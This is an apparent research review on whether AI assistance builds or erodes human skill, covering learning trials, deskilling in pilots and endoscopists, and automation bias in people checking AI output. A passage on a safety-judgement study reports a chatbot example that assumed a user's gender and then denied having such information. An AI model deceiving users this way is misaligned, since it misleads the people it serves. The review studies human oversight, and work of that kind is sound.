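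The assistant occasionally broke down, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, workers still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they had the assistant. If they had only been copying its suggestions, they should have gone back to their old speed. Workers who had used the tool for three months were much faster during an outage, but those who had used it for only a month were not. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that the system helped workers learn and retain answers.

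The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and the chats that came in during them may have been unusual. The researchers could also measure only how long each chat lasted, and a chat can be short because the worker quickly gave a wrong answer. No one tested whether workers could recognize a bad suggestion, which an overseer would have to do.

Still, the workers probably learned something. The developers had trained the assistant on successful conversations, so its suggestions included methods that the best workers already used. Half of the chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access, so workers saw the same problems repeatedly. They decided whether to send each suggestion, followed only 38% of them on average, and saw how the customer reacted.

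The workers who had followed the most suggestions from the beginning sped up the most during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not speed up at all. This seems to contradict the Trio trial, where the people who relied most on the AI scored worst. One possible reason is that a support worker can read a two-sentence reply before sending it and then see whether it works, whereas a programmer can paste in a whole solution unread and, if the code runs, nothing prompts her to go back and read it. However, the support workers also chose how closely to follow the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the six patterns.

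### Tests after a delay

A quiz taken minutes after a task may be a poor measure of what people will know when they need it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 undergraduates right after the task and again about a week later. The students had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain technology, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. About half could use AI.

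On the immediate test, taken without AI, the control group scored 56.3% and students given access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. On an unannounced test a week later, the control group scored 50.0% and the AI group's advantage was 3.9 points (p = 0.068). Part of the first gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during that test. Excluding those students cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but chance remains a reasonable explanation for the 3.9-point advantage.

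Students who had the AI write for them handed in much better essays than the control group. When they wrote about the same topic a week later without AI, the advantage was gone. Only 9% of the AI users used it solely to write for them, so the comparison is based on very few people.

A trial with a longer delay had the opposite result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes this 2025 trial by André Barcaui, which had 120 students. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The two trials also used different material and methods, so the longer delay may not explain the difference.

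### What separates the gains from the losses

Shen and Tamkin's result does not represent all research on learning with AI. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The results vary widely and seem to depend partly on how much of the thinking people still do themselves.

Fan distinguishes between how an assistant is set up and which parts of the work the person actually does. Researchers can randomly assign the set-up, but a person may still follow hints passively or check every line of an answer the assistant gives. None of the trials Fan reviewed randomly assigned the mental work itself. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that come closest, in which researchers randomly steered people towards using the same AI as a tutor. Later test scores rose in four of them, including a school mathematics trial in which the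 assistant held back answers. These experiments are better evidence than the six patterns because people did not choose their group.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied how much it cost people to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. Between the first and last phases, the rate at which people earned rewards without AI rose by 1.95 for those who never had AI, 1.66 for those who had expensive help, and 1.32 for those who had cheap help. The statistical evidence is weak (p < 0.10, one-sided), but the order is what we would expect if each request for help replaced a little practice. Even the group with cheap help improved, which suggests that never-skilling often means learning more slowly rather than not at all.

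How people use the time they save also matters. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same maximum time, and nearly all students used most of it. Those with AI access spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, so anyone who saved time stopped earlier. Most workplaces probably resemble the second study, with the saved time going to the next task.

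The trials also tested different abilities. The gains in Contractor and Reyes' trial were in knowledge of a subject and the ability to write about it, while the largest losses in the Trio trial were in debugging. A student may remember a chatbot's clear explanation of CRISPR a week later, but learning to find a bug may require having been stuck on one. An engineer might therefore learn the refund policy faster with an AI and still be worse at noticing code that breaks it. This is a guess, because no single trial has compared the two effects directly.

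Prior knowledge may matter too, but the evidence on who benefits is inconsistent. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. The customer support study found the largest productivity gains among newcomers, but only while they were using the assistant. If the result for lawyers is more representative, an assistant's drafts are least likely to teach the people who most need to learn.

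### Does a quiz score predict who catches real errors?

A quiz has to measure what people know without AI's help. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale in students' mathematics results. After ChatGPT's release, students' results on problems AI could easily solve, relative to other problems, got worse in supervised tests but better in unsupervised ones. Someone who saw only the unsupervised results would have concluded that students were learning more.

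Even if people answer a quiz honestly, their scores may not predict how well they review code. People answering a debugging question know to look for a bug, while the engineer reviewing the refund change has no such warning. Shen and Tamkin also reported quiz scores without false-alarm rates, so readers can't calculate d′ to find out whether the AI users were worse at telling faulty code from correct code.

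Balepur and colleagues provide the best evidence that a quiz can predict practical work. After answering questions about their code, students had 20 minutes to extend their game without the agent by adding a new way to win, coloring the symbols and building a reset button. Students who had scored higher on the questions did better, even after accounting for how well their first version worked and their scores on a test of programming knowledge.

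The agent users understood their code less than the chatbot users did, but they did about as well on the extension because they started with better code. Good AI-written code can make up for poor understanding for a while, at least when people are adding to it, but it is less likely to help them notice that the code is wrong.

To measure that, researchers could ask the two groups of Trio learners a month later to accept or reject a batch of Trio programs, some of them faulty. None of these trials included such a test. The 17-point quiz gap is a reason to expect that people who learned with AI would miss more errors, but an employer couldn't use it to estimate how many more faulty refunds they would approve.

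## Do experienced people lose skills they hand over?

An engineer who spent ten years fixing problems with refunds before she had an AI assistant knows where refunds go wrong. But she may lose that skill (deskilling) after a few years of only approving the assistant's code.

### How skills fade without practice

Psychologists were measuring the loss of unused skills long before AI assistants existed. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. They found practically no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would then score lower than about 92% of people who had just finished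 it.

People retained physical skills better than mental ones, and skills judged on speed better than those judged on accuracy. Checking an AI system's work is a mental skill judged on accuracy, so both findings suggest that it fades relatively fast. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later analysis of the same kind, also links greater mental demands and longer gaps without practice to greater skill loss.

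These figures don't carry over directly to the engineer. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 1,344 results from 457 reports, says earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps. The engineer has also practised for a decade, and she still handles refunds every day, having given up only part of the job.

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and found that relearning a list a month later took about a fifth less time than learning it the first time. Nonsense is easy to forget, so a meaningful, well-practised skill probably comes back faster. Someone's first attempt after a long break therefore shows what she could do in an emergency, but she might do much better after a week of practice.

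### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and simulators let researchers measure how well they fly without it. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a landing approach by hand, guided only by needles that showed how far they had strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. Employers may therefore be wrong to treat seniority as proof that a reviewer can still review. Aviation regulators avoid this mistake by requiring pilots to have made recent landings as well as hold a licence.

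Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) found something similar in a simulator study of 66 airline pilots. Very recent flying was related to how the pilots moved the controls, a subtler measure than how closely they kept to the flight path.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied both the handling and the thinking that manual flight requires. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their performance, and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

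This result is more worrying because recognizing a failed instrument is close to what an overseer of AI does. Pilots whose thoughts wandered while the automation was flying tended to have more trouble with these tasks. With 16 pilots, that is weak evidence, but it suggests that monitoring can maintain a skill if the monitor follows what the machine is doing and thinks ahead.

The two larger studies are compatible with Casner and colleagues' finding that handling skills survive. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations in almost eight times as many pilots, so they could detect a decline too slight to worry an examiner. A more serious problem is that all three studies compared pilots with one another rather than with their own earlier performance. Long-haul pilots differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, including the aircraft they fly, and some of Casner's pilots may never have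 been good at navigating without a map.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) does include a record of doctors' performance before they used AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

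Late in 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. The software was then on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before it was installed with those from the days it was off in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change so the doctors could get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

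The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). If worse detection explains the whole fall, the doctors were missing every adenoma in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. They did not find fewer cancers or fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

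However, the share of examinations that find an adenoma depends on both how many patients have adenomas and how many the doctor misses, and nobody knows either number. It is therefore not a detection rate in the sense used for code reviewers. A fall in this share could come from lost skill, less effort on AI-free days, a change in the patients, or less time per patient, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

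Much else did change in this case. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The increase may overstate their extra work, because the study didn't count the screening examinations they had stopped doing. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether they were rushed.

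The patients from the waiting lists may also have been healthier. If this explained the whole drop in the overall rate to 22.4%, the doctors would have found adenomas in only about 14% of the 587 additional patients, half the earlier rate. That is about the rate among patients under 60 in the study (14.8%). Such a large difference would be surprising, because the median age of patients examined without AI fell only from 62 to 59, and adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients.

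The results from days with AI add to the doubt. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than on AI-free days but less than the 28.4% they found before they had the software. In randomized trials, such software raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, so we would expect a rate closer to 36%. Either the patients or the working conditions had changed on both kinds of day, or the doctors were searching so much less carefully that the software couldn't make up for it. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is also small enough to be chance.

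Much of the fall came from a few people. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though chance could explain the men's drop. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as we would expect if those three months had been unusually good.

Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change of habits is more likely. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) say that doctors who expect software to spot growths may practise spotting less and put their attention elsewhere, for example into exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this isn't harmful in itself but becomes unsafe if hospitals don't maintain the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with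 the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not definite conclusions.

A change of habits would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Until it is reversed, though, the doctor misses the same growths either way.

### Looking for the effect elsewhere

In June 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presented the Polish result as a sign of how quickly AI can erode ability. A trial published the same month, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such erosion. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

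Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones, which count adenomas of any size.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
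|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed reliably between the first stage and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a fall from 28% to about 23% is still possible. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of these doctors, who had found polyps less often than the group average at the start, did few examinations in the last stage.

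Both results could be right. When the Polish doctors' unaided results fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may be temporary. Or the Polish doctors may have mainly missed small adenomas, which the Norwegian study would not have counted. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with the software than without it, and if they largely ignored it, they never handed over the skill being studied.

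A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had the software. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that the two groups were similar. The study included 53 doctors, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Their unaided detection didn't decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas from the start continued to improve. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI.

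In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer in 31 patients examined without the software but in only 16 examined with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. If so, such hidden differences could also have distorted the researchers' reassuring result.

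Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that many trials of the software may exaggerate its benefit, because doctors in the comparison group use AI at other times and may have become worse without it. A study of US veterans' hospitals avoids this problem by comparing 42 hospitals that received the software with 97 that did not. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the first group and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% in the second, so the benefit seems to be real. The researchers didn't know which examinations had used the software, so they couldn't say whether unaided skill had suffered. The lead researcher, Jason Dominitz, still regards deskilling as an open question.

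In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026), Sánchez classifies the evidence of lost skill in colonoscopy as a "signal", a label for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations. That seems fair. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, but the later studies make a large and lasting loss less likely.

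### A month of judging news with a chatbot

Doctors rarely find out which growths they missed, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested people on questions with known answers. Its 67 participants were ordinary adults, not experts. In three sessions over four weeks, they judged whether news pictures with headlines were real or AI-generated fakes. In each session, they first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of any mistakes, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

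The chatbot was reliable because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong. When people started with a wrong answer, they changed it after 81% of conversations. The table, calculated from the published differences, shows accuracy in percentage points above or below people's unaided accuracy at the start of the first session.

| Judgements | First session | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
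| Alone, at the start | 0 | +3 | −7 |
| Same items, with the chatbot | +22 | +19 | +19 |

The changes in the first row could be due to chance. But people also judged new items alone after the conversations, and their accuracy on those items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nearly all of this fall came from the fakes, where accuracy dropped by about 26 points over the month. Accuracy on real news hardly changed. People were catching fewer fakes while raising about as many false alarms, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′) must have fallen. If they had only become more willing to accept what they saw, they would also have done better on real news.

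This pattern doesn't fit deskilling well, because people recovered most of their performance by the start of the next session and lost it again within forty minutes. Tiredness, boredom or a habit of waiting for the chatbot would fit better. The later fakes may also have been harder, since there were only 49 items in total. Rani and colleagues couldn't rule out any of these explanations because they had no group that did the same task without AI.

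The study gives better evidence that people failed to learn. After two long sessions with an accurate chatbot that explained its reasons, they were no better at judging news on their own in the third. Even so, 18 of the 67 became more convinced over the month that the chatbot was teaching them.

### Why Go players got better

Professional players of the board game Go have improved in the years since machines surpassed them. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used such a program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they compared the player's estimated chance of winning after it with the estimated chance after the move the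 program would have chosen.

Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often tried moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

One objection is that a program rates players highly for copying programs. Players can memorize openings from a computer without understanding them, and some of the improvement probably comes from this. But a memorized opening helps little once the opponent does something unexpected, so memorization is unlikely to explain all the new moves. Selection may also account for some of the improvement, because professionals who failed to adapt would have lost more and so played fewer recorded games.

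Unlike the endoscopists, the players handed over almost nothing. Tournament rules forbid them to consult a program during a game, so every serious game both exercises and tests their skill without AI. They typically use the program afterwards, when they have committed to a move and can see at once how much it hurt their position. An endoscopist sees the software's mark while she is still looking, and she seldom learns about growths that she and the software both missed. Players also earn their living by playing unaided, which gives them a strong reason to learn.

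Shin and colleagues didn't test which of these differences matters, so this explanation is only plausible. They also measured how well people play, not whether players can tell when the program is wrong. Still, the Go evidence makes it hard to argue that working alongside a much better AI always wears down human skill. An engineer who writes her own refund code and then compares it with the AI's version is using AI much as a Go player does. If she only approves the AI's version, her position is more like the endoscopist's, except that she does even less of the original task.

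### Does the skill come back?

To measure recovery, researchers would have to record a loss of skill, let people practise again and then retest them. None of these studies did all three. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the software away but found no loss, so they had no recovery to measure. They suggest that deskilling fades, but they base this on a comparison with the Polish doctors, who differed from theirs in many other ways. Rani and colleagues saw low scores at the end of one session and better ones at the start of the next, but their participants had probably rested more than they had practised in between.

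The pilot studies suggest that pilots with more recent practice perform better. If the practice is the cause, more of it should restore performance. Haslbeck and Hoermann therefore recommended giving long-haul crews extra training or letting them move more often between long and short routes. Testing the same long-haul pilots again after a few months of short flights would provide much stronger evidence.

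Even less is known about skills that people haven't used for many years. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, told Scientific American about accountants who had forgotten several routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system. Research on relearning gives some reason to expect that such people would need less time to relearn a task than beginners would need to learn it. But it doesn't establish whether they would need days or months, and a company that has just lost its automated checker may have only days.

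## Do people catch fewer AI errors when an AI helps them check?

An engineer who has lost none of her skill can still miss a wrong exchange rate because an AI reviewer approved the change before she opened it. Researchers usually study this kind of automation bias over a short period, comparing people who have an AI's help with people who don't, or people given good advice with people given bad advice. These studies measure how far people defer to a tool while they have it, but not whether they have lost skill.

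### Automation bias before chatbots

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and decision aids. It found that people monitor a system less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't fix this. People also make errors of omission, such as overlooking the exchange rate because the AI reviewer didn't flag it, and errors of commission, such as "correcting" sound code because the AI reviewer wrongly flagged it. Experts and teams make both kinds of error, so adding a second engineer who sees the same AI verdict won't reliably prevent them.

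The review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Other measures can still reduce it, as payment and feedback together did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

Radiology provides some of the clearest figures. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Beside each scan they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

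| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told its best readers from its weakest. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the scans wrong.

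The figures probably overstate the harm in a real clinic. They compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping people. The suggestions also did not come from a real AI system, and the researchers set the error rate themselves.

Other studies suggest that experience can protect people more fully. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar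 difference among trainee radiologists. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant breast cases but had little effect on trainees who had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

These simulations are small, with only three readers at each level in the aneurysm study. But they give a reason to think that lost or missing skill makes automation bias worse, because someone who can't form her own view of a scan has little basis for rejecting the software's. The studies compare different people, though, and nobody has followed one group of radiologists to see whether they defer to the software more as their unaided skill declines.

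### A large test on safety judgements

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger comparison on tasks closer to AI oversight. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Other datasets covered factual questions, cultural knowledge, reasoning puzzles, people's preferences between chatbot replies, and cases where the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently.

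Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's. In the first condition, they worked without AI.

In the second, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short justification. The researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters couldn't simply pick the one with the highest confidence.

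In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the others blank. Raters could edit the answers it filled in.

Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of items, groups given the candidate answers on 61.7%, and groups given the subtasks on 64.5%. Judging by these averages, neither kind of help changed accuracy much.

### How the average hides the lost corrections

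The picture changes when the items are divided according to whether Sonnet, answering by itself, got them right. It did so on 65.3% of them. The published figures give the following accuracy for the human groups:

| Groups | Items Sonnet got right | Items Sonnet got wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | about 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With candidate answers | about 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

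The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how often Sonnet was right:

Unaided: 0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% ≈ 62.5%

With candidate answers: 0.653 × 83.5% + 0.347 × 20.6% ≈ 61.7%

Out of every 100 items, groups with the candidate answers got about five more right where Sonnet was already right, but between five and six fewer right where Sonnet was wrong. These changes almost cancel out in overall accuracy, but the loss matters more to someone overseeing the model, because a company with access to Sonnet would have had the extra correct answers anyway. The share of all items on which people could have corrected the model fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, a drop of nearly half.

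Average accuracy becomes an even more misleading measure of how well people check a model as the model becomes more reliable. If the model were right 95% of the time and people's accuracy on each kind of item stayed as it is in the table, unaided groups would score about 74% and assisted groups about 80%. The help would look like a clear success, although assisted groups would still catch far fewer of the model's errors than unaided groups.

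Help with subtasks followed the same pattern. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong and rose by 11.5 points where Gemini was right.

A rough d′ can help show whether people became worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones or just became readier to agree with it. This estimate counts a person's right answer as a caught error when the model was wrong, and a person's wrong answer as a false alarm when the model was right. d′ falls from about 0.37 without help to 0.15 with candidate answers. With subtasks it hardly changes (0.41 to 0.46), which suggests that people had mainly become readier to agree. But many questions had more than two possible answers, so people could disagree with the model and still be wrong, and the unaided groups never saw the model's answer. These values are therefore only weak evidence that the two kinds of help impaired checking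 in different ways.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that these are "not identified causal effects of assistance". They ran the conditions in separate online studies during July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. People who signed up for one study may have been more careful than those who signed up for another.

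On some tasks, a few people could account for the differences in accuracy. On detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Missing more unsafe plans would worry an overseer most. But only 11 people made all the unaided judgements for that dataset, about 175 each, and 21 made those with candidate answers.

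The quality of the advice varied too. On the factual and cultural questions, Shi and colleagues let the models search the web when they answered alone, but not when they helped people. The candidate answers lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points. Without those 300 questions, they would have raised average accuracy by about a point. On the questions about treating groups differently, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

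Deference is still the most likely explanation for much of the drop in corrections. The drop was large and appeared with both kinds of help. It is also consistent with Shaw and Nave's more controlled experiment, in which people whose assistant was wrong did worse than people working alone. A randomized version of Shi and colleagues' study would show how much of the drop came from the help rather than from differences between the raters.

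### How help can lead people away from the right answer

Raters can show automation bias even when they are given a list of candidate answers that includes the right one. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the answer the model favoured was wrong but another candidate was right. Among raters who chose something from the list, only 11% chose the right candidate on the deception task and 16% on the task about preferred replies. They could not see which answer the model favoured, so they must have inferred it or found its justification more convincing.

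In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic", and it picked an answer that assumed the user was a man. When the user then asked about gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw a model's list of possible answers chose the wrong one. The list gave a confident justification for "not deceptive" but a hedged one for "deceptive", beginning "one could argue". A model will probably argue badly for answers other than the one it favors, so a list of options may contain much less disagreement than it seems to.

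The subtasks were supposed to direct people's effort to the parts the model was unsure about. But on the cultural questions, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. As a result, people mostly read the model's judgements instead of supplying missing ones.

Not every loss came from people copying a wrong conclusion. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year had a certain relation to those of two other people. The model's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each subtask started from a different fact the model had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director. The raters trusted the subtasks and had no way of knowing which ones to doubt.

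Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested similar help earlier in the year in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. On the 122 test questions, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with it, which was only 0.6 percentage points better than the model alone (37.7%).

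The improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, with about two-thirds of it on questions the AI had already got right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second change could easily be due to chance. Unlike in Shi and colleagues' study, people did not correct the AI less often than before. But an overseer would want the help to make them better at correcting the AI, and it didn't reliably do so.

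Xu and colleagues also found that dividing a question into subtasks did not help people detect deception. When a suspicious conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, so nobody considered whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. An overseer who lets an AI plan her check may therefore complete every item on its list without checking for deception.

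One response is to collect people's judgements without AI help and then decide, item by item, whether to use theirs or the model's. In Shi and colleagues' data, a perfect rule for choosing between unaided groups and Sonnet would have reached 78.0% accuracy. A less accurate checker can be more useful if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. On seven of the eight datasets, the groups corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than the groups overall.

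Nobody knows the perfect rule, though. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Rules based on the model's confidence leave people out when the model is confidently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, 39 human corrections went unused because Sonnet's answers were unanimous but wrong.

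### Programmers who thought the code was fine

In those experiments, an AI helped people answer a question. An engineer more often receives finished work and has to decide whether to accept it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent that wrote its code straight into their file. The researchers made the agent's code correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment describing the problem.

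Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the automatic checks before they could move on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

People readily identified the visible defects, which a comment pointed out, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a manager could have learned almost nothing about whether it was fixed by asking them how sure they were.

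Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would have worked somewhat better. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they fixed. These ratings are useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than others.

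One of the tasks was close to the engineer's own work. The agent had to write a function that added up a member's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Someone could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its code, without finding the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero, but a person would only think of that test if they suspected that refunds might go wrong.

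The researchers traced how far people got with each of the 71 silent defects:

| What people did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without following these steps, one through a generic check and one by reading the code. Most of the failures came at the early steps. People rarely accepted the code without doing anything, but in many cases what they did could not have revealed the defect. One participant said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

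Some of this was surely automation bias, since people relied on a passing check after the researchers had told them not to. But some people may not have known what to test. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the same code without an agent, so it can't show that having an agent made people miss more defects.

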